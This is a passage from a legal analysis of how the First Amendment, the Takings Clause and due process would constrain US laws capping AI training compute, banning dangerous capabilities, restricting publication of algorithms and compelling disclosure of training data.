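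In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. The majority treated source code, the version of a program that people write and read, as expression because cryptographers used it to state their hypotheses precisely and to check each other's work. The majority offered no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs, because the record contained no evidence about whether people used it expressively. Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they write that the court declined to protect object code.

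The *Bernstein* opinion, often cited for the slogan "code is speech", is not binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before more judges. The rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein says the State Department settled with Bernstein and let him post the program. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for 3D-printing guns, Judge Krause says only that the rehearing became moot.

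Another professor, Peter Junger, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court considered what software does later in its analysis, when it applied intermediate scrutiny to the export rules. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

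*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment covers both source code and object code when one programmer shares them with another. But it upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted the program's capacity to make a computer unlock a disc. The court also repeated a rule from an earlier case about trading software that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech.

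Training a model looks much more like giving commands to a computer than like sending a message to a colleague, so under the Second Circuit's rule, a developer would have trouble getting any First Amendment protection for it.

### The gun-printing case

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who aren't registered or licensed gun manufacturers. On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against the company. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code but not "purely functional code", and that whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas.

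Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music. She wrote that playing or composing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do a job without anybody expressing anything. Courts in the Third Circuit must now consider whether the code is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates.

The answers to most of these questions would weigh against treating a commercial training run as protected speech. The chips execute object code, the communication goes directly to a machine, and the purpose is to build a product. A university running a small experiment to test a published hypothesis would have a better argument, and it might also claim a right of scientific inquiry, an idea raised in the debate over human cloning.

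Defense Distributed lost partly because its complaint didn't explain what its files contained or did. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) therefore suggested that technology companies have a better chance of protection if they can show that their code is expressive. That may be hard to show. On 10 September, a federal judge in Delaware upheld a similar ban because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that gun-printing code was expressive, according to CoastTV's *Federal judge strikes down Delaware ghost gun restrictions as unconstitutional*.

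The Supreme Court may decide whether the First Amendment automatically covers communicative code. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) argued that the appeals courts now disagree on this question. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, and as of 2 December the docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). A ruling would matter a great deal for sharing training code but might not settle much about running it.

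### Arguments for protecting training

Villasenor, who doubted that any agency could order a moratorium, also asked whether the First Amendment gives people a right to compute, but left the question open. In Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, he imagined a government ban on training or using models above a certain size. Supporters would say the ban regulates computation and affects artists only incidentally. Opponents would answer that people use generative models to make prose, images and music, so limiting expression would be one of the ban's main effects.

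His main example was *Unsupervised*, a 24-foot-square AI artwork by Refik Anadol at New York's Museum of Modern Art. The example is a good argument against banning small models. But Anadol almost certainly needed only a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations, so a cap at that level would not affect artists like him.

A developer could also claim a right to use lawfully obtained information. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for marketing, and remarked that creating and disseminating information are speech. Training analyses information and arguably creates it. However, Krause treated the remark as a side comment and attributed the ruling to Vermont's attempt to suppress marketing messages it disliked. A compute cap doesn't suppress any message, and developers could still read, keep and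 sell the same data.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relied on two rights that the Supreme Court already recognises, one of which is the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people send back a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it overturned a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book, because booksellers who were responsible for the contents of every book would stock fewer books. Barthold concluded that the government can't keep information from readers by regulating AI companies instead.

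The other is the right to editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Court said that social media companies make expressive choices when they decide which posts to show. Barthold argued that AI companies do something similar when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its safeguards. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) also relied on *Moody*.

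Selecting data is the part of training that most resembles editing, but a compute cap hardly restricts it. Using the formula from the first section, a developer that settles for a model with 100 billion parameters can train it on this much data within a limit of 10^25 operations:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 word fragments

That is 17 trillion, about four times the data in the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters. The developer could choose any books it liked, but its model would be smaller.

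A better precedent for developers is *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publishers used. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974. There was no evidence that the state wanted to censor anyone, but the Court reasoned that a government that can single out the press for a special tax, and aim it at a few large publishers, could use the tax to punish criticism. A developer could argue that chips are to AI what paper and ink are to newspapers, and that a threshold of 10^25 operations also affects only a few large companies.

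The free speech group FIRE compares AI to the printing press and argues that the government can't regulate the press any more than it can regulate the words it prints. This goes too far, because printers must follow fire codes and pollution limits like any other business. *Minneapolis Star* protects publishers from burdens that the government imposes only on them.

Courts have also protected steps that come before speech. In *ACLU of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2012), the Seventh Circuit held that the First Amendment covers recording police officers at work in public, because a right to publish recordings would be largely ineffective if the state could forbid making them. A developer would argue that the right to publish a model's writing likewise depends on being allowed to train the model.

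### Arguments against

The comparison with recordings works only if a model's outputs are speech. Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that they aren't, because nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Developers build language models that can output almost anything, including things the developers have never thought about or would reject. Users ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. The model has no constitutional rights, and a company has speech rights only because the people in it do.

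Salib still gave outputs some protection, either as something people have an interest in hearing or as a tool for producing speech, like a loudspeaker. The government has more freedom to regulate speech protected on those grounds. Barthold replied that readers have a right to information whatever its source. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, also emphasised readers and listeners. He argued that the ban on viewpoint discrimination applies to restrictions on AI, but acknowledged that the extent of listeners' rights is unsettled.

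Judges have said little about this question so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, but the judge refused to dismiss it on that ground because they hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. The parties later settled.

Barthold and Sunstein seem right about laws that censor chatbots' answers. A rule against chatbots criticising the president would restrict what people can read, whoever the speaker is. But a training cap applies regardless of what a model would say, and people could keep using existing models, so the right to receive information gives developers a weaker argument against a cap.

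A model's parameters, or weights, are easier to exclude from protection. Mark and Scher compared them to object code, since engineers don't discuss trillions of numbers one by one. They thought the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which people write in readable programming languages and study in graduate courses. Rozenshtein agreed about weights and pointed out that even an expert can't understand a model by reading its numbers.

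Rozenshtein allowed two exceptions. Publishing weights as a protest against regulation would be expressive. And a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it prevented them from using the model at all. He compared this to a ban on selling a video game, which would violate players' rights even though the game's object code isn't protected. The second exception could also apply to a training ban, because people can't use a model that was never trained.

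The government has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on what weights are. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials sought to close an adult bookshop for a year because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court held that the closure didn't require First Amendment scrutiny, because prostitution has nothing to do with selling books. It said courts should apply that scrutiny if the penalized conduct was itself significantly expressive, or if the law inevitably singled out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota's ink tax did.

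Whether a cap singles out speakers would depend partly on its wording. A cap on all AI training above 10^25 operations would apply equally to models that write text, design proteins or drive cars, although many of the largest runs have produced language models. A cap on language models alone would be much easier to challenge.

The choice of plaintiff could also matter. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, asking which facts would best show that creating and using frontier AI is expression, and who outside the AI labs could sue. Courts would probably be more sympathetic to a newspaper that wanted to train a large model on its own archive than to a company building a general-purpose product.

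### A cap on compute

A judge who followed *Arcara* would apply only rational basis review, and the cap would almost certainly survive. A more cautious judge might take the approach in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as content-neutral, and unanimously upheld it under intermediate scrutiny.

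Intermediate scrutiny for laws that restrict expression incidentally comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. Such a law is valid if it meets four conditions:

- Congress has the power to pass it;
- it furthers an important or substantial government interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
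- it restricts expression no more than is essential to that interest.

Congress can rely on the commerce power, and preventing catastrophic attacks is plainly an important interest. The government's motives are a bigger legal risk. If the sponsors of a cap say they are worried about AI propaganda or persuasive chatbots, a developer will quote them to argue that the law targets expression. Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI systems would be safer reasons to give. The government had a similar problem in *TikTok* because it feared both that China would collect Americans' data and that it would manipulate what users saw. The Court avoided the problem by concluding that Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone.

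The cap doesn't have to be the least restrictive measure available, but the government must show that it would protect the public less effectively without the cap. That will become harder to show as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved each year, a model that once took 10^25 operations would take 1.25 × 10^24 after three years. That model would fall well under the cap, which would still stop larger runs that might be harmless. Revising the cap regularly would help the government make its case.

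Under the lead opinion in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television, the government would also have to show that the harms are real, "not merely conjectural", and that the law will reduce them in a direct and material way. To defend a compute cap, officials would need evidence that some models can do serious harm and that dangerous skills tend to increase with training compute. They would also need to explain why testing finished models wouldn't work nearly as well. One answer is that thieves can copy a finished model, so a test after training may come too late.

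In *TikTok*, the Court gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about a threat from China. Judges might defer less in a case about an American company, but they wouldn't require a catastrophe to happen before upholding a restriction.

If a court treated training as speech, the Sanders-Casar licensing system would be a prior restraint, because developers would need official permission in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required licensing officials to decide quickly, give applicants prompt access to a court, and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require all of these safeguards for park permits, because the city's rules applied regardless of what people said. Officials still needed clear standards, and courts had to be able to review their decisions.

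Mark and Scher thought a licensing scheme could meet these requirements. The bill's open-ended opening pause would not meet them as easily, because a developer couldn't get a decision while the pause lasted.

### A ban on named capabilities

Congress could instead ban training models to have particular dangerous skills. This would target the danger more directly than a compute threshold, but a court would be more likely to treat it as a restriction on content. The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law is content-based, and therefore faces strict scrutiny, if it applies to speech because of the topic or message expressed.

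Whether a training ban restricts protected speech depends largely on which skill it targets. Breaking into a computer is an action, and so is modifying software, which is on the Sanders-Casar list of banned characteristics. A ban on training a model to do either would look like the DVD law in *Corley*, which targeted what a program could do. A ban on models that can explain how to make a nerve agent is different, because an examiner would decide whether a model was illegal by reading its answers on one subject. Mark and Scher considered instructions for a biological weapon to be speech and advised legislators to prepare for strict scrutiny.

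The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations how to resolve conflicts peacefully. Federal law forbade giving them "material support", including training in a specific skill. The Supreme Court accepted that the law restricted the group's speech because of its content, but upheld the law six to three. The government didn't have to prove that either organisation was planning an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher concluded that uncertain future harms can justify a restriction on speech.

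However, the Court in *Holder* emphasised that the group would be working with foreign terrorists, and it didn't extend its ruling to independent speech. An AI developer usually sells to the general public. The decision would better support a ban on supplying models to terrorists than a ban on training models.

Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to prove that the banned skill makes an attack materially easier. Textbooks and search engines already provide a good deal of chemistry and biology, so a model's high marks on a virology exam would be weak evidence. A more useful study would give one group of novices the model and another only the internet, then compare how well they perform a harmless version of the dangerous task.

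Officials would also have to show that less restrictive safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, wouldn't be enough. Their case would be stronger with evidence that users can get around refusals, such as the reports that led to the June 2026 export directive against Anthropic.

Deception, also on the Sanders-Casar list, would be even harder to ban. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. A model that can write a convincing villain can probably also deceive people. A rule limited to fraud would be safer, since, as Sunstein noted, speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect when it comes from a person is also unprotected when it comes from AI.

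Rules about training data, such as the filtering the British draft would allow, raise a similar difficulty. An American rule requiring a developer to leave out certain books would interfere directly with what Barthold calls editorial choice, and would probably face strict scrutiny. Requiring a developer to disclose its data raises a separate question of compelled speech. When xAI sued California over such a requirement, a court found that the state could probably impose it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

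### A ban on publishing algorithms

Better training methods undermine a compute cap, so a government might want to keep them secret. The First Amendment is a much stronger obstacle here. A research paper is speech in the ordinary sense, and an order not to publish it is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional.

In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government tried and failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treated these words as the legal test, although they come from a concurring opinion that only one other justice joined.

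A federal judge in Wisconsin did issue such an order in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), against a magazine that planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The Atomic Energy Act allowed the government to seek an order against publication, and it treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment they were created, even if the author had worked from public sources. The judge thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear destruction. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and no higher court ruled on whether the order was valid.

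An order against an AI paper would be harder to justify. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet caused comparable destruction. Cyberattacks since then give the government more evidence about the danger of particular models, but a paper on training methods is further removed from an attack than a model is. Its readers would need thousands of chips and several weeks to produce a dangerous model. The government could restrict the chips instead, so a working compute cap would weaken its case for censoring the paper.

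The government would reply that a bomb also takes years of work and rare materials, and that the judge in *The Progressive* found that the article might help a country build one sooner. To make the same case about an algorithm, officials would need to show what a particular paper's method makes possible, who has enough chips to use it, how soon they could do so, and that the method isn't already known. The last point would be hard to prove in a field where many research groups work on the same problems.

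Congress could improve the government's chances by defining the secret information narrowly in a statute, since several justices in the Pentagon Papers case noted that Congress hadn't authorised an order blocking publication. It could also punish authors after publication instead of stopping them beforehand. That would avoid the presumption against prior restraints, but the law would still be content-based, and a trial might reveal more of the secret.

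Voluntary secrecy avoids the constitutional problem. Mark and Scher recount that around 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld several papers that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, wrongly concluded that it would not, and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. AI companies already keep many training methods secret for commercial reasons, and the government can require secrecy from anyone given access to its classified research.

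## Can a developer refuse disclosure as compelled speech or a taking?

A developer probably can't refuse to confidentially give a regulator facts about its own training runs. It has a better case for refusing to write opinions about the dangers of its models, or to publish secrets that competitors could use. But if a law takes a trade secret, the usual remedy is compensation, and the developer still has to disclose.

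The closest case so far is a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to a California law on training data called AB 2013. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### What AB 2013 requires

Since 1 January 2026, developers that offer generative AI to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets online. The statute lists twelve topics for the summary, including who owns the data, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, roughly how much there is, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and how the developer modified it (Loring 2026, *When Courts Become The Regulator*). Developers don't have to publish the datasets or the model's weights.

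AB 2013 would do little to help officials enforce a training cap, because it doesn't require developers to publish a model's number of parameters. Suppose a developer reports using 10 to 20 trillion word fragments. If the model has 400 billion parameters, the formula from the first section gives between 2.4 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^25 operations, but an official who didn't know the number of parameters couldn't do this calculation.

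The summaries might be more useful for checking safety precautions. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a nonprofit that supports the law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for weapons, and that outsiders need data transparency to know whether a developer has removed it. Developers must describe how they cleaned their data, but a high-level summary might not mention a particular filter.

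### Why xAI lost the first round

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and made three claims. It argued that California was compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth. It also argued that the law was too vague, an objection that belongs with the due process questions in the next section. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

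On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued, because he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims. He did accept that xAI could sue, partly because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

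The trade secret claim failed for lack of detail. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Loring noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, which made it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would reveal anything valuable. xAI can still try to prove its claim later, and courts can receive evidence of a trade secret under seal.

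The speech claim came closer to succeeding. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". That wasn't enough for an injunction, but California could still lose the case.

### The three speech tests

Courts have three main tests for laws that make companies say things, and California's chances depend on which one applies.

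The compelled-speech test that is easiest for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. Most disclosure laws pass the resulting test, which lets the government compel a commercial disclosure if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

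In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. The Court applied a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech, under which the government must have a substantial interest and the law must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

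Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that dictate what someone must say. A disclosure law avoids it mainly by regulating commercial speech, but judges disagree about what counts as commercial speech and whether *Zauderer* applies when the disclosure isn't meant to prevent misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warned legislators that both questions have become less settled.

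Bernal treated the AB 2013 summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He was inclined to think them factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court had made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to decide whether California had demanded more than it needed. (Loring described him as applying *Zauderer*, but the passages that Sokhansanj and Arnold quote fit their account better.)

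On appeal, xAI argued that commercial speech means speech proposing a transaction, and that it had no economic motive to publish its summaries. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, answered that food companies have no economic motive to disclose saturated fat either. It compared the summaries to ingredient labels, and noted that xAI's lawyers had compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data was secret. The comparison doesn't settle much, because a food label lists ingredients without giving the recipe, and the parties disagree about whether AB 2013 demands the equivalent of the ingredients or the recipe.

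The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the November hearing, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate change, both of which bear on what a training law could require.

### Facts and opinions about risk

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech, racism, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The court suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. But the law compelled companies to express opinions by making them explain their approach to politically contested categories, and it failed strict scrutiny.

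A law that compels developers to state opinions may be unconstitutional even if it keeps those opinions confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The law exempted the assessments from public disclosure, but the court still applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

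The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, described in Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). California wanted large companies to publish three kinds of information about climate change:

| Required disclosure | Test | Preliminary result |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own emissions, and those from energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | Allowed |
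| Emissions by its suppliers, customers and other third parties | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| Financial risks from climate change | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

The court objected to the risk reports because companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation, and make value judgments on a contested subject. One of the three judges would also have blocked all the emissions reporting, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

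The compute used in a finished training run is much like a company's own emissions, because the developer can calculate it from its records without expressing a view about AI. Planned compute is a slightly harder case, since it concerns the future and the court contrasted climate predictions with figures for past emissions. But a developer that has booked 10,000 chips for March can report the booking without predicting how the model will affect society.

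Requiring a compute provider to report on its customers resembles requiring companies to report third parties' emissions, which California couldn't do. But a provider already has its customers' chip-hours in its billing records, whereas companies would have had to collect the emissions figures from others or estimate them.

A duty to explain how likely the next model is to cause a catastrophe would be much more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. The government might still win under strict scrutiny, because preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but it would have to explain why its own experts couldn't make the assessment. A safer law would require developers to hand over test results and let officials interpret them. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advised legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments.

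### When disclosure takes a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get its pesticides registered. The agency wanted to use the data to evaluate competitors' products and to publish some of it. Whether this was a taking depended on what the law said when Monsanto submitted the data:

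- **Before October 1972**, the law promised no confidentiality, so there was no taking.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law promised to protect them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- **From October 1978**, the law told companies how the agency would use and disclose their data. Monsanto could accept those terms in exchange for registration, so there was no taking.

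Monsanto couldn't get an injunction even for the middle period, because it could seek compensation afterwards. A developer challenging a federal disclosure law as a taking would be denied an injunction for the same reason.

Monsanto had submitted its data through a licensing system, so a developer forced to disclose without getting a licence in return would have a stronger claim. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, described two ways the developer might win. A regulation is automatically a taking if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. Otherwise courts apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which New York had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Under that test, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations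 behind the investment, and whether the government's action resembled an ordinary seizure of property.

Musser found only one case in which a court invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. One judge thought publication would destroy the secrets' entire value. Another thought the rule that a total loss of value is automatically a taking applied only to land, and relied instead on the *Penn Central* balancing test.

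The more recent drug-price case, the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), is better for regulators. Oregon requires drug companies to explain certain price increases to a state agency, which normally withholds trade secrets but can publish them if the public interest requires it. The court upheld the law. It reasoned that the public-interest exception made it unreasonable for companies to expect absolute secrecy, and it treated the reports as commercial speech.

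The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, has asked the Supreme Court to review both parts of the ruling. According to PhRMA (2026), one issue is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever have reasonable expectations about their trade secrets. If they can't, heavy regulation would weaken a developer's claim to compensation as well as make surprise inspections easier to justify. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views. The Court eventually hears about 70–75% of cases in which it does this, according to a figure quoted in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* by Morgan (2026), who hopes the Court will reverse the ruling.

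### Musser's proposals

Musser expects more of these claims from AI companies because trade secret law is often their only protection. Copyright requires a human author, and model weights come from a mathematical process, so copyright may not cover them. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, which may rule out many new algorithms. Once a trade secret becomes public, the owner loses the property right. Even partial disclosure can do harm. For example, attackers who know how a developer collects data can plant misleading material online for the developer to collect.

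He stressed that the law is uncertain and made four proposals. The first was to stop treating transparency as the preferred answer to every problem, since legislators can set performance standards or rely on liability instead. Officials enforcing a compute cap would still need some information, but they can ask for the total number of operations without requesting the training method.

Musser also suggested that when disclosure is a condition of a licence, the statute should not promise permanent secrecy. This follows *Monsanto*, although he acknowledged that some scholars would see it as an unconstitutional condition on the licence.

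The third proposal, arbitration over compensation, may be the most useful. Musser attributed the result in *Philip Morris* to the companies having no way to get compensation, whereas the Supreme Court accepted the arbitration system in *Monsanto*. An arbitration clause could therefore save a disclosure law even if some disclosures were takings.

Compensation claims could be large. At the assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the 7 million chip-hours needed to reach 10^25 operations cost about $21 million. A developer whose weights leaked from a government server would ask for more, because a successful model can earn far more than its chips cost.

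Musser told regulators to prepare for litigation. They could argue that the government may sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and that states have more freedom when they protect public health. The emergency argument is stronger when a model is already attacking hospitals than when a developer must file a routine quarterly report.

### Summaries, compute reports and weights

The same developer might have to publish a training-data summary, tell a regulator about its next run and let inspectors examine its weights. Its objections would differ:

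| Duty | Compelled speech claim | Takings claim |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a training-data summary | Uncertain, and stronger if the summary requires opinions | Weak for broad categories, stronger for details competitors could use |
| Report planned compute to a regulator in confidence | Weak if the report contains only dates and figures | Weak while the report stays secret |
| Hand over weights or code for inspection | Weak, because the files already exist | Weak for supervised access, strong if officials publish the files or give them to competitors |

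**The compute report** is the easiest to defend. Its dates and figures should also satisfy the Fourth Amendment test for business records. The date a large run will finish might interest competitors, but they won't see it in a confidential report. xAI's argument on appeal also helps the government. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI tried to distinguish *Stolfi* as a case about reports to the government, not disclosures to the public. But xAI is also backing PhRMA's challenge to Oregon's reporting law, so it may soon abandon this distinction.

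Confidentiality protections work only if the government can keep the information secret. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised confidentiality, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential forms online. That case concerned freedom of association, which disclosing a chip count would hardly affect, but a developer would certainly cite it if an agency with poor security asked for its model weights.

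Weights and code need stronger safeguards. Producing an existing file is more like answering a subpoena than writing a statement, so the speech claim is weak even if the code is expressive. The property claim depends on what officials do with the file. The secret keeps its value if they test the model on the developer's own machines and leave without a copy, but if they copy it to a government server, a single theft could destroy the secret and put a dangerous model in the thief's hands. The inspection law should therefore require testing on the developer's premises wherever possible and restrict who can take part.

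Federal law already provides some protection. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, exempts confidential commercial information. But a later statute could authorise disclosure, so a training law should specify what officials may release.

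An American law should also limit how officials use the information, and it could copy the limits in the British draft. In *Monsanto*, the agency could take a trade secret without publishing anything, by using one company's confidential data to approve a competitor's product. An AI regulator would run the same risk if it passed a developer's training method to a rival or to a government laboratory building its own model.

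Advance notice helps in two ways. If the statute says from the start what the government may publish, developers can't reasonably expect secrecy for runs they begin later. AB 2013 is weaker on this point because it also covers systems released before it passed, which Loring thought might strengthen xAI's takings claim. The government can also notify a developer before each release, as federal agencies generally must before releasing a company's confidential commercial information under the Freedom of Information Act. Under *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the company can ask a court to review the agency's decision, which gives it a chance to stop the disclosure before the secret is lost.

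These safeguards are in tension with Musser's advice not to promise permanent secrecy. Congress could resolve this by making different promises for different information. It has no good reason to publish the weights of a dangerous model, so it would lose nothing by promising to keep them secret. It might want to publish compute totals after a run ends, or details of a serious accident, so it should reserve the right to publish that information before developers submit it.

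## What process is owed before training is stopped or punished?

Suppose a law bans training runs above 10^25 operations. A developer has told the regulator that it is training a smaller model on 10,000 rented chips. On day 20, an inspector finds that the developer has booked the chips for 87 days, long enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations. The regulator wants to halt the run, seize the chips and the partly trained model, fine the company and prosecute its managers.

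Under the US Constitution, officials can halt a training run before a hearing in a real emergency if they hold one soon afterwards. They need a jury before they can force a company to pay most fines, and the law must clearly define an offence before they can send anyone to prison for it. The government could also ban training generally, probably without having to compensate developers, although that is less certain for a very long pause that it calls temporary.

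### The halt

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Due process usually means notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. Congress doesn't owe each developer a hearing before it passes a general ban (*Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, 1915). But an order that stops one company's run is a decision about that company, so it requires some process.

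The developer must first show that it has a protected interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university didn't renew a lecturer's one-year contract, and the Supreme Court held that he was owed no hearing because he had no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to a second year. Mark and Scher thought courts were unlikely to find such an entitlement in a model that doesn't exist yet, although money already spent on its design might support a claim. They advised Congress to specify at what stage an entitlement begins.

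Whether anyone is entitled to train a model matters more for licence applications than for stop orders. The developer in the example has a lease on 10,000 chips and owns a partly trained model, and the halt interferes with both. A court could find a protected interest in the lease and the model without deciding whether there is a right to train.

How much process the developer gets depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. Courts weigh three factors:

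- the importance of the private interest;
- the risk that the procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the burden of the extra safeguards.

At the earlier price of $3 per chip-hour, the idle chips cost $720,000 a day, so a mistaken five-day halt would cost $3.6 million. The developer can save the model and resume later, which limits the harm. The evidence leaves some risk of a mistake because, although the booking is suspicious, the developer may have planned several small runs. A short meeting could settle whether it did. The government's interest in preventing a catastrophe is very strong, but by day 20 the run has used only about 7 × 10^24 operations and won't reach the limit for another nine days, so there is time to hold a hearing before ordering a halt.

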